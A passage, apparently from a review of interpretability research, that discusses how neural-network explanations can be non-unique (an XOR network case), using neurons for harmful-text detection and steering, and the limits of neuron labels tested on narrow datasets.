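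Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show that the problem remains even when an explanation passes every possible test of this kind. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer yes if only the first condition holds. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer yes if either condition holds.

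The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to check every group of neurons. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing an intermediate value in each, making the corresponding change in the neurons and comparing the outputs. Each algorithm matched the network perfectly in several different places. They also searched for subnetworks first and then interpreted them, and found many that computed XOR without error by themselves, each with several consistent interpretations. An explanation of a larger task has to account for more, but there are also many more candidate explanations, so it is unclear whether the ambiguity grows or shrinks with size.

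One response that Méloux and colleagues discuss is to stop asking for a unique explanation and require only that an explanation predict the network's behaviour or let us control it. Neurons do fairly well by this standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detect harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream steers a model about as well as trained methods.

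In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects to the work on neurons because its predictions and control are only as good as the range of text used to test them. A main purpose of interpreting a model is to foresee what it will do in unfamiliar situations, where a description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may fail. In the example of the three phrases, the labels "blue" and "square" fit every phrase, but so do "blue square" and "blue rather than square". If a red circle then produces activations of (2, 1), the label "blue" is wrong, and the experiments on blue coats and squares could not have revealed the error.
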